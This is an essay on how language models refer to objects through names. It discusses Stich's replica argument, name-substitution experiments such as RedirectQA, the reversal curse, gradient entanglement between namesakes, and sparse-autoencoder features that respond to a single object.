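Pictures in the training data can add a new connection between a model and an object, even if the model has no live view of the object. A model that learns from a photograph of Pelé has a source of information about him that doesn't pass through anybody's description, though the photograph, like text, is still a record.

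Live camera input makes a larger difference because it lets the system respond to a person whose name it doesn't know and who doesn't fit any description it has stored, like the man seen in fog in Burge's example. Suppose a robot with a camera follows one of two identical twins through a crowd. If it keeps to the same twin when they change places, its state depends on that particular man and not on how he looks. A robot that switched between them without changing its behaviour would be responding only to a type of appearance.

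Search tools mostly extend chains of names. A system that finds the newspaper article about Rosa Teixeira acquires a connection with her, even if training left no trace of the article. It may also find later documents and correct the mistake about the raffle. But the connection depends on the search finding documents about the right person. If the system retrieves a page about a namesake and combines it with what the user said, its information has two sources, and we have to ask which is dominant, as we did with Pelé and his son, but now within a single conversation.

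These connections also make a system's surroundings more important. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program called Lockdown, which reports whether it is safe to go outside. Albert runs it in Oslo and Beth runs it in Stockholm. The same output, "safe", concerns Oslo on his computer and Stockholm on hers.

### Exact copies with different beliefs

Stich had used a similar case to argue against including beliefs in scientific psychology. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (Stich, 1978), he imagines a machine that makes an atom-for-atom replica of him. Stich believes he has tasted a bottle of Château d'Yquem 1962. The replica would also answer "Yes, I have" if someone asked, but it has just come into existence and has never tasted wine.

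Stich proposes a principle of psychological autonomy. It says that the properties psychology uses to explain behaviour must depend only on an organism's current, internal, physical properties. A person and an exact replica would therefore share all of them. The argument is:

1. By the principle of autonomy, Stich and his replica have all the same explanatory psychological properties.
2. His belief that he has tasted the wine is true, and the replica's corresponding belief is false.
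3. If one person's belief is true and another's is false, they aren't beliefs of the same type.
4. Therefore, having that type of belief isn't an explanatory psychological property.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs about other people and things. If two replicas look at different cups, and only one contains tea, "that cup contains tea" can be true for one replica and false for the other.

The principle allows that surroundings and history matter to us. Stich says that some ordinary psychological properties are hybrids, which combine an inner state with something outside it. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He may not *know* this, if the person who told him was only guessing. But his belief explains his answer equally well whether or not he knows it. If Stich is right, being about one particular object is also a hybrid property.

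Two archives could run identical copies of a language model, with settings that make the same input always produce the same output. Suppose a user at each archive types, "João Silva, our new donor, played for Santos. Please write a label for his shirt." The two users mean different men named João Silva, only one of whom played for Santos. Both copies perform the same calculations and write the same label. If each copy has formed a belief about its own archive's donor, only one of those beliefs is true.

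As with Fodor's programs for chess and the Six Day War, you couldn't tell from the inner workings of either copy which Silva its belief was about. Knowing which Silva it was also wouldn't help to predict the words on the label, so by the principle of autonomy, a science of the model's inner workings should ignore this difference between the copies.

### Replies to the replica argument

One reply is to reject the principle. Burge has argued that psychology can legitimately describe inner states by their relations to the environment. Whether we need to mention those relations depends largely on what we want to explain. A copy's inner workings may be enough to explain why it wrote the words "João Silva, Santos player", but we have to mention the man himself to explain why his shirt is in a display of Santos players' shirts when he never played for the club. Stich could answer that this second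 explanation combines a psychological part with facts about the archive. That answer is coherent, but it leaves most of what the archivist cares about outside psychology.

Another reply divides the content of a belief in two. Jerry Fodor proposed that replicas share a *narrow content*, which determines a truth condition only in combination with their surroundings. The copies in the archives would share something like "the donor this user is talking about played for Santos", which yields a belief about a different Silva in each archive. The shared part resembles a mode of presentation and could explain what the copies have in common. But the English phrase only approximates this content, since the copies needn't be thinking about users or what anyone is talking about.

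One can also question whether we ordinarily count the replicas' beliefs as different. Hewson, in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*, put this question to 15 psychology students and 135 people who answered an international call by e-mail. Hewson's target was Stich's 1983 version of the argument, which relies on a claim about how people classify beliefs.

In one story, adapted from Stich, Tom has heard a few facts about Eisenhower, whom he knows only as "Ike". Dick, a Victorian, has heard the same facts about another man called "Ike", Reginald Angell-James. Each says, "He was some kind of politician who played golf a lot." In another story, Sara sees Jim pass her window dressed like his twin brother Sam and thinks that Sam is walking past. Jane sees the real Sam pass her own window and has the same thought in the same words. Participants said whether the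 two people in each story had the same belief or different beliefs.

Some versions stressed the similarities between the two Ikes and others stressed the differences. In some, participants learned that the purpose was to predict behaviour. Hewson concludes that, contrary to Stich, people tend to favour a narrow account, on which beliefs with the same causal role are the same even if they concern different people. The believers' past beliefs also affected the judgements.

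The story of Sara and Jane is a better test of Stich's premise that a true belief and a false one must differ than the story of Tom and Dick. Sara's belief is false and Jane's is true, so calling them the same conflicts with the premise. Tom's and Dick's statements are both true, so someone could call their beliefs the same and still accept the premise. The question is also ambiguous, because "same belief" might mean that two people would put their beliefs in the same words, or that the beliefs make the same claim about the same person. Someone who answers "same" in the verbal sense can still agree that Sara was wrong about who was outside.

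If people judge models in the same way, many would say that the two copies in the archives believe the same thing. That answer makes sense for someone who wants to predict what the copies will write next, but an archivist who has to correct the wrong label needs to know which man each copy's label is about.

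## Whether a model's answers change when only the name changes

If a model used names only to look up a record, its answers about Pelé wouldn't depend on which of his names the question contained. We can check this by asking a question twice, changing only the name, and comparing the answers. This applies the substitution test for belief reports to the model itself.

To run this test on a large scale, researchers need many facts and at least two names for each object. Nishida and colleagues took both from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. Wikipedia redirects a reader who looks up "NYT" to the page for "The New York Times", and many redirects have labels that record what kind of name they start from, such as an initialism or a birth name. Some redirects don't start from another name for the page's subject. For example, a book's title may lead to the page about its author. They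 therefore picked out 33 labels that clearly mark a different name or spelling for the same thing.

### RedirectQA

Their dataset, RedirectQA, covers 14,672 facts of 16 kinds, such as a person's occupation or place of birth. Each fact comes with a main name, the title of the Wikipedia article, and at least one alternative. This gives 15,888 pairs of questions in which only the name differs and the correct answer stays the same. To avoid ambiguity, the researchers dropped main names that several Wikidata entries shared, and alternative names that were also the main label of an entry.

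They tested 13 models. Ten belong to the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 families, whose training text is open to inspection, and the others are Qwen 3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Before each question, the model saw 15 sample questions with answers, all about other kinds of fact. These are some of Pythia-12B's answers:

| Question | With the main name | With the alternative name |
|---|---|---|
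| Occupation? | David Guetta: DJ (right) | Jack Back: actor (wrong) |
| Sport? | José García Castro: baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II: soccer (right) |
| City of birth? | J. M. Coetzee: Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee: Cape Town (right) |
| Occupation? | Stan Coveleski: baseball player (right) | Stan Covaleski: actor (wrong) |

Every model gave some answers that switched between right and wrong when the name changed. Switches were least common for variant spellings, such as a missing accent or full stop, and most common for alternative names and abbreviations. Misspellings and other common errors generally fell in between. Initialisms like "NYT" were especially hard, while long versions of a name caused less trouble, possibly because they contain words that help the model find the fact. Larger models were more consistent within several model families, but not in all cases.

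Sometimes a model answers better when given the alternative name, as with Pepillo II. Wikipedia's editors choose titles that readers will recognise, but a model may have learned more from texts that use another name. An observer who reports a model's beliefs under an object's standard name therefore can't assume that the model has most of its information under that name.

### Rare names for well-known people

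If a model memorised facts separately for each name, its accuracy with a name should depend on how often that name occurs in the training text, and not on how often the same object appears there under other names. Nishida and colleagues tested this with the ten models whose training text they could search. They used a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia entries, and counted how often each object appeared under the name in the question and under any name. After they removed cases with a count of zero, about 4,300 combinations of a fact and a name remained for each body of text.

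An object's total mentions and its mentions under the name used in the question both predicted accuracy, but the two counts tend to rise together. The researchers therefore computed partial correlations, which measure how closely accuracy follows one count after allowing for the other. When Pythia-12B answered questions with alternative names, the partial correlation was 0.146 for total mentions and 0.064 for mentions under that name. With main names, it was 0.148 for total mentions and practically zero for mentions under the name. So if two names are equally common, the model tends to do better with the one whose object is also mentioned often under other names. This would be surprising if the model stored facts separately for each name.

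The effect is small. A partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy that the other count leaves unexplained. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the frequency of an alternative name predicted accuracy better than the object's total frequency did. Other explanations are also possible. Facts about famous people may be easier to guess, and if the linking program misses many uses of a name, total mentions may partly stand in for the missed uses. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model's access to facts is partly but not wholly tied to particular names.

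### One name for several things

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) had earlier run the converse test in *To Know or Not To Know?*, keeping the name and varying the object. They chose 49 names that stand both for a company and for something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. They first made sure that all six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, could describe either thing when told which one was meant. Then they asked for a property that only one of the two things has, such as the founding year of Apple. They checked whether the answer was about the right thing, but not whether it was accurate.

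The models chose the right reading of a name 80.0% of the time when the question gave only the name, and 90.5% of the time when it added a hint, as in "company Apple". They had a preferred reading of many names, usually the one whose Wikipedia page had more visitors. Without a hint, they were right 85.4% of the time when the question called for the preferred reading and 74.5% when it called for the other one. None of the six models took "Boeing" to be a person when asked for Boeing's date of birth.

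So a model can use different information in response to the same string, as Peter does with "Paderewski". Someone who replaces one name with another should also check that the model isn't answering about a more popular bearer of the new name. Given "Jack Back", for example, a model might answer about some other Jack.

Sedova and colleagues also asked the models to confirm information from their own earlier answers, and none confirmed all of it. GPT-3.5 denied that Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave the same date as his real date of birth, so a denial like this is poor evidence that a model believes otherwise.

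### A worked example

Here is an invented example. We ask a model about 100 facts, using two names for the object of each, and get these results:

| | Right with the second name | Wrong with the second name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the first name | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Wrong with the first name | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The result flips for 25 + 5 = 30 facts. If success with one name were independent of success with the other, we would expect both answers to be right for 0.80 × 0.60 × 100 = 48 facts, and the result to flip for 44. Both answers are actually right for 55, so the model is more likely to be right with one name when it is right with the other.

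This still doesn't show that the two names lead to the same information. Suppose 40 of the facts are so easy to guess that the model gets them right with either name. Of the other 60, it gets 40 right with the first name and 20 with the second. If these successes are independent, both answers will be right for 60 × (40/60) × (20/60) facts, or about 13. Adding the 40 easy ones gives 53, which is nearly the 55 we found.

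We therefore need to know how often the model would be right without recognising either name. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) used a control of this kind, removing the name from the sentence to see what the model would output by default. We could also replace the name with a made-up one in the same style.

In a pilot study for RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues gave Pythia-12B 14,489 pairs of questions based on an older dataset, PopQA. One question in each pair used the main name and the other used an alternative name. The model answered both questions correctly in 4,285 pairs and neither in 6,775. It was right with only the main name in 2,821 pairs and with only the alternative name in 608, so changing the name changed whether the answer was correct in 3,429 pairs, or 23.7%. If success with one name were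 independent of success with the other, we would expect about 2,400 pairs with two correct answers.

The 23.7% figure applies to one model on these questions, and it could make the model look better than it is. Nearly half of all pairs counted as consistent only because the model was wrong both times. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly with the main name, it got about 40% wrong with the alternative name.

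### Frege cases and failures of access

The 25 invented facts that the model gets right only with the first name have two main explanations. In a Frege case, the model treats one object as two, as Lois Lane does. In a failure of access, it connects the names and has the information but fails to retrieve it when the question uses the second name. People have such failures too. Someone may know that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain and still be unable to answer when a quiz asks which river Clemens worked on as a pilot.

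We can distinguish a Frege case from a failure of access by asking the model, in a new session, whether the names belong to the same person. Denial suggests a Frege case, while agreement suggests a failure of access.

Each question needs a new session because a model responds to the whole conversation. If it has just called Pelé a footballer and Edson Arantes do Nascimento an actor, it may deny that they are the same man because its earlier answers suggest they are different. If the identity question comes first, it puts the names side by side, which may help the model answer a later question about Nascimento with information about Pelé. *Thinking to Recall (2026)* reports that models recall a fact more easily after producing related facts, so even a chat about Brazilian football might help.

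Suppose that in new sessions the model denies the identity for 15 of the 25 facts. Before we call these Frege cases, we should ask the same question about the 55 facts it got right with both names. If it also denies the identity for 33 of those, the rate is 60% in both groups, and the denials don't help explain the flips. We should also ask about pairs of names that belong to different people, since some models answer yes to nearly every question and others answer no.

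Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names referred to the same thing. It answered yes for 33.4% of the pairs that did and about 29% of the pairs that didn't. Averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of pair gives 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from chance, so we can learn almost nothing from its denials about which names it connects.

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, tested whether models recognise that two names belong to the same person. The test covered 601 people, each with two names used in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the true pairs (two names for one person) when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. It rejected nearly all the false pairs (names of different people) in either script. Gemma-2-2b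 accepted more than 90% of the true pairs, but also most of the false ones.

Gopal and colleagues also measured how strongly Qwen favoured "yes" or "no" before answering. On a held-out set of 120 people with names in Devanagari, adding one fixed amount to every "yes" score raised its average accuracy on true and false pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. The model's scores separated most true pairs from most false ones, although nearly all of them fell below the level at which it would say "yes". Its "no" answers therefore don't establish that it takes most of these people to be two different people.

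Some of this could come from spelling, since two names for one person often look alike. A program that only compared spellings scored 93.3% on the same pairs. When the researchers chose false pairs with more similar spellings, the program's score fell to 79.6%, while a probe that used Qwen's activations still reached 90.8%. So in at least some cases where Qwen denies that two names belong together, its activations seem to contain the information that they do, and we shouldn't count those denials as Frege cases without further evidence.

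A model may also deny an identity because it has never come across one of the names. We could test this by asking several more questions about Nascimento, each in a new session. If the model consistently describes him as an actor born in Lisbon, it seems to have a second body of information, and so resembles Lois. If it calls him an actor in one session and a lawyer in the next, it is probably guessing and has no belief in a second man.

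A yes to "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" can also mislead, because the question practically gives away the answer. A better test is to ask what "NYT" stands for, or to have the model choose the right name from several plausible ones.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

A name can give clues even to someone who doesn't recognise it. Pythia-12B may have answered "baseball" for José García Castro only because the name sounds Spanish and many baseball players have Spanish names. It may have answered "soccer" for "Pepillo II", the same man, because that sounds more like a footballer's nickname. If both answers were guesses, neither reveals how the model thinks of him, even though "soccer" is correct. Made-up names in the same style would also help test this. If "Pepito III" gets the answer "soccer" too, we have little reason to think the model recognised Pepillo.

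Wording is another possible cause. If a model often changes its answer when we rephrase a question but keep the name, some of the flips would have happened anyway. Nishida and colleagues repeated their comparison with a second wording of every question and found largely the same differences between kinds of name, so it is unlikely that one awkward phrasing produced the whole pattern. To find out how much the name adds, we could use the two wordings in RedirectQA to compare how often answers flip when only the name changes with how often they flip when only the wording changes.

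*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks (2025)* seems to point the other way. It reports that different ways of phrasing the subject had no significant effect, and that the fluency of the sentence mattered more. But it compared only a few phrasings of each subject, because trying every alternative name would have taken too much computing. Small changes of form also made little difference in RedirectQA, so the two results may be compatible.

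A model that answers correctly under both names may still have a separate mode of presentation for each. It might have learned "footballer" once for "Pelé" and again for his full name, as someone might write the same note in separate files on Feynman and Gell-Mann. It would then pass the test for this fact without connecting the two names.

The experiment is better at ruling out explanations. If the answer still flips under these controls, the model isn't using the name merely to find a record that every other name for the same man would also find. But a flip alone doesn't show that the model has two modes of presentation, because Frege's constraint concerns a rational thinker who accepts one thought and doubts another. If a model agrees that the names belong to one man and still answers differently, the difference looks more like poor recall than two ways of thinking about him.

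### Newer models and other languages

The models tested in RedirectQA are well behind the strongest systems of 2026. The tested version of GPT-4o-mini, for example, dates from July 2024. So we can't assume that current systems change their answers as often, or for the same reasons.

Later models still fail to recall some facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when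 answering directly and 11–12% when they could reason in writing first.

Calderon and colleagues varied the wording of the questions and the direction in which they asked about each fact, but not the names. Wording made no significant difference. By reasoning, models designed for it recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning might also help when only the name changes, since a model could write down that Nascimento was Pelé and then answer correctly. We could look for this identity in the model's written reasoning, although a model might also use it without writing it down.

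Reasoning models don't automatically make the best use of this opportunity. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models (2026)*, adding a cue to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by a little over one percentage point on two sets of factual questions. However, *Thinking to Recall* found that models were less likely to reach the right answer if they invented facts while reasoning, so a model that began by falsely recalling Nascimento's films might then answer incorrectly.

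Ai and colleagues replaced only the subject of an English sentence with the equivalent name in one of 52 other languages. The models' predictions generally changed more when that language was unrelated to English or used a different script. Ai and colleagues cite Frege for the principle that names with the same reference should convey the same knowledge. This reading of Frege is only partly right, since his puzzle about Hesperus and Phosphorus arose because such names can convey different knowledge.

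*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. The better a model could translate the names of the subjects between two languages, the more consistently it recalled facts in both, with correlations above 0.7. When the researchers put the English name into a question in another language, accuracy and consistency both improved, so the name itself seems to have been part of the problem. The correlations alone would not show this, since they could just mean that models are better at some languages than others.

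Reasoning models also have this difficulty. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, asked five of these models about local facts that probably appear in only a few languages of the training text. After controlling for question difficulty and the models' skill in each language, they found that a right answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely when the question was in the same script as the fact's original language.

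For three of the models, they then began the reasoning with the name of the relevant person, place or thing in its original language. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points on questions in a different script from that language and by 0.5 points on questions in the same script. For the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% on different-script questions, compared with 32.7% on same-script questions. Supplying the name closed part of the gap, as we would expect if the model had the information but failed to retrieve it from the unfamiliar name. The rest of the gap may come from other words in the question, or from errors and ambiguities in translating it.

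## Whether a model keeps one internal representation for each object

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether two names for one object lead to the same body of information or to two separate ones. So they examine the activations between the name and the answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes.

### From a name to a stored fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has attention and a feed-forward block that works on each position in the text separately. As in the example of "Michael Jordan plays", the model combines the tokens of a name and then retrieves information associated with the name. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) summarises earlier findings on which layers do this. The lower layers produce a vector at the last token of the name, and this vector stands for the whole name or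 perhaps for its bearer. The middle layers work on the vector, and the upper layers prepare the output, often encoding words beyond the next one.

Much of the stored information seems to come from the feed-forward blocks, which Mor Geva and colleagues describe as key-value memories. Each hidden unit in a block responds to a certain pattern in the incoming vector, called its key. When the unit is active, it adds another vector, called its value. A unit that responds to the vector for Pelé might add a value that makes "football" more likely.

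A mental file on Pelé would have to meet three conditions:

- His various names and descriptions lead to the same state.
- What the model learns about him under one name becomes available, through that state, under the others.
- Changing the state changes the model's answers about him.

The state could be a vector that exists only while the model processes a text. The vector would then identify the object, as a record number identifies a record in a catalogue, and the weights would store the information about the object.

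### The reversal curse

In 2023, researchers found that models often can't use a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which they learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and gave GPT-3 further training on sentences about them. For 30 of these people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases. The largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions about the first two groups:

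| Order in training | Right when the question keeps the order | Right when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder with a long description than with a name. For people whose names had come before their descriptions in training, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better, and neither did a small one trained on 40,000 documents.

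Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This experiment is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private people. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

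Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training adjusts the weights. When a model learns to predict "the director of…" after "Daphne Barrington", the adjustment may add information about the film to its representation of her. Adding information about her to its representation of the film would not improve that prediction.

The failure largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt rather than only in the training data. Given "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" and then asked who the director is, GPT-3 models of four sizes answered correctly 96.67% to 100% of the time, whether the name or the description came first.

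People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect this stark. If you learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, you could normally say who the first woman in space was.

The curse could also affect what a model knows about names. Suppose it has read many times that Pelé's full name was Edson Arantes do Nascimento, but has never read a sentence that starts with the full name and ends with "Pelé". It might give the full name when asked for Pelé's, but fail to answer "Pelé" when asked who Edson Arantes do Nascimento was. Because identity holds in both directions, a proper record of it would let the model get from either name's file to the other, but this model's link would work only from "Pelé".

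### Recall that starts from names

Perhaps the models had connected each name with its description in both directions but couldn't produce the answer unaided. Lin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) by retraining six chat models on the same kind of invented facts and adding multiple-choice questions. A question might give a description and four names to choose from.

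When the name had come before the description in training, Llama-3-8B named the person from the description only 2.7% of the time without multiple-choice options, but picked the right name 78.3% of the time with them. When the description had come first, it named the person 86.1% of the time without options but scored only 31.4% with them, where guessing would give 25%.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to recall facts starting from names. When they prompted four models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, between 70% and 100% of the facts had a name as their subject. Given four names, a model searches for a fact about each. This works if it learned "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of…", but fails if it learned "The composer of… is called Uriah Hawthorne". In one case, a model that had learned the second form attributed Hawthorne's symphony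 to another of the four people.

Mere association between a name and a description can't explain these results, because the two appeared together equally often whichever came first. The model behaves as though it stores its information under the name. It can apply that information to a description if the question includes both the name and the description, which is more than the original experiment suggested. But a single representation of a person should make the information equally accessible however the model learned it.

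### Learning about entities instead of names

Wang and Sun asked whether transformers can learn reversal at all. They trained small models from scratch on artificial facts such as "*x* stands in relation *r* to *y*". Each entity and relation had its own embedding, the vector with which a model starts processing a token, so the models never had to recognise an entity from a name made of several parts. The models saw each fact in both directions for one set of entities and in only one direction for another set. Wang and Sun then tested them on the direction they had not seen.

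The models succeeded, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.98. This measure is the average of scores that are 1 when the right answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 when it is second, 1/3 when it is third, and so on.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. By default, ten entities shared each first name and ten shared each surname. With these names, the models got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, whatever their depth. They used the same standard kind of architecture and training objective as before, so the failure came from having to work with names.

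They conjecture two causes. One is *inconsistency*. When a model reads about Mary Stone, it forms a representation of her in the lower layers. When it is about to name her, it forms one in the upper layers. Nothing in training forces the two to match, so training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" may attach information to the representation used to name her but not to the one used to read about her. If that is right, a model can represent one person as two, even when she has only one name.

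The other cause is *entanglement*, in which learning about one entity disturbs what the model has learned about another.

### How learning about one person changes another

Suppose a model is learning about two women, the clerk Rosa Teixeira and a singer called Rosa Almeida. Let **a** and **b** be the vectors that represent them at the end of the lower layers. The last feed-forward block produces these vectors by adding up the values *v*ᵢ of its hidden units. Each value counts according to how active its unit is, which is αᵢ when the model reads Teixeira's name and βᵢ when it reads Almeida's:

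a = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ

Training tries to reduce the loss *L*, a number that measures how bad the model's predictions are. The gradient ∂L/∂a gives the direction in which changing **a** would increase the loss fastest, so **a** ought to move the opposite way. But training can't adjust **a** directly. It adjusts the values, and each value may contribute to both women:

∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b

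One step of training, with step size η, changes each *v*ᵢ by −η ∂L/∂vᵢ. If the activities αᵢ and βᵢ stay the same, **a** changes by the sum of these changes, each multiplied by αᵢ:

Δa = −η Σᵢ αᵢ(αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b) = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − ηαᵀβ ∂L/∂b

Here ‖α‖² is the sum of the squares of the αᵢ, and αᵀβ is the sum of the products αᵢβᵢ, which measures how much the two patterns of activity overlap. The term with ‖α‖² moves Teixeira's vector where it ought to go. The term with αᵀβ moves it where *Almeida's* ought to go. (The derivation ignores bias terms and the residual connection, which carries a block's input past it unchanged.)

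For a small example, take three hidden units and vectors with two components, the first for "clerk" and the second for "singer". "Rosa" activates the middle unit, and each surname activates one of the others:

- α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), so ‖α‖² = 2 and αᵀβ = 1.
- Teixeira's vector should move towards "clerk", so ∂L/∂a = (−1, 0).
- Almeida's vector should move towards "singer", so ∂L/∂b = (0, −1).
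- The step size η is 0.1.

Then Δa = −0.1 × 2 × (−1, 0) − 0.1 × 1 × (0, −1) = (0.2, 0.1). Teixeira's vector moves 0.2 towards "clerk", as it should, but also 0.1 towards "singer", only because she shares a first name with a singer. The change would have been (0.2, 0) if the names had activated no units in common, and (0.2, 0.2) if they had activated the same units. In the latter case, the model would have been no better at telling the women apart after the step.

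The formula also applies to two names for one man. If "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" activate entirely different units in this block, αᵀβ is zero, and a step that improves the vector for "Pelé" leaves the vector for the full name unchanged. For a system of files, we would want a large overlap between names of one person and none between names of different people. The actual overlap depends on the spelling of the names and the weights in earlier layers. Training might adjust those weights to produce the overlap we want, but this update does not guarantee it.

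Wang and Sun tested both conjectures by changing the model. To reduce inconsistency, they had it predict the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. It then learned to reverse many facts. Deeper versions did worse, and some scored almost zero when twenty entities shared each part of a name. Widening the layers helped a little. They got a much larger improvement by replacing the last feed-forward block of the lower layers with a memory layer, which in effect gives each distinct name its own vector. The memory layer alone did not help a standard transformer, so entanglement can't be the whole explanation.

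The repaired model could also combine facts learned separately. From "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", it could work out and store the value of Z, which standard transformers completely failed to do. This is close to how a file should work, since each new fact about X becomes available wherever X appears. But the repair depends on each entity having exactly one name, and Wang and Sun note that the memory layer would hinder learning where there are synonyms. A model built this way would represent Teixeira and Almeida separately, but it would also start by treating Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento as two men.

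### Training that makes facts reversible

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training sentences and left the model alone. They trained a small Llama model on 100 invented marriages with questions and answers such as these:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
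- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The model later answered about half of questions such as "Who is Bob's wife?" correctly, even though the answer isn't in any of these sentences. Without the added identity statements, it answered almost none correctly. With "The name of Alice is Alice" in place of the sentence about Alice's husband's wife, the model never learned to reverse the facts.

According to Ma and colleagues, the model succeeds because it learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, so when it learns that Alice's husband has Alice as his wife, it extends this to Bob. This looks a lot like pooling information about one man from two ways of referring to him, but the model may be relying on the shared *name*. A model that pooled information whenever two expressions led to the same name would mix up namesakes. Accuracy also fell with longer names, from close to 100% for single-token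 names to about 10% for three-token names.

Models that don't write strictly from left to right have less trouble recalling facts in reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Masked diffusion models also learn by filling in blanks, and they generate text the same way, step by step. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026), two such models learned facts about parents and children in one direction and got between 44% and 54% right in the other. Three left-to-right models scored between 0.5% and 16%. One of them, Qwen-3.5-4B, recalled at least 99% of the facts in the original direction but at most 3% in reverse. This model is recent but small, and the largest current systems may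 differ.

A model trained to fill in the hidden word "Alice" in "Alice's child is Bob" learns to recover Alice from Bob. The blank comes before Bob in that sentence but after him in "Bob's parent is…". Jeon and colleagues argue that the model can still use what it learned because it stores the strength of the evidence from Bob to Alice separately from their positions in the sentence. Attention then determines how much of this evidence reaches the blank. In a one-layer model, they changed only how it represented positions. The model got 11.5% of reversed examples right when position affected the stored evidence, and 43.1% or 99.8%, depending on the method, when position affected only attention.

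In this theory, the evidence from Bob to Alice and the evidence from Alice to Bob are still two separate numbers. Masked training strengthens both, while left-to-right training strengthens only one. So a model could answer in both directions without having one shared record of the fact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for a single internal representation of each object. They trained BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and a version of Gemma that saw each passage first with some words hidden and then complete. On invented celebrities, BERT reversed 86.4% of the facts and Gemma 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0%, so the models needed practice in predicting that entity.

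They then compared the activations just before each answer. A fact and its reverse were far apart, and the researchers found no consistent linear step that led from one to the other. They conclude that the models had stored two entries. This is plausible, but some distance is unsurprising because the model was about to produce different answers. A model could also store two entries for a fact and still use one representation of the person in both. The study doesn't settle whether the models do this, because its distance measurements suggest that Gemma groups facts by their subject more than BERT does, while its probes suggest the opposite.

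### Features that respond to one object

Other researchers have looked for representations of objects directly by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

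So very different inputs can lead to the same state, and that state affects what the model writes. But the intervention was crude. Swapping the feature for another bridge's would have been stronger evidence of a file if the model had then given that bridge's length and opening date.

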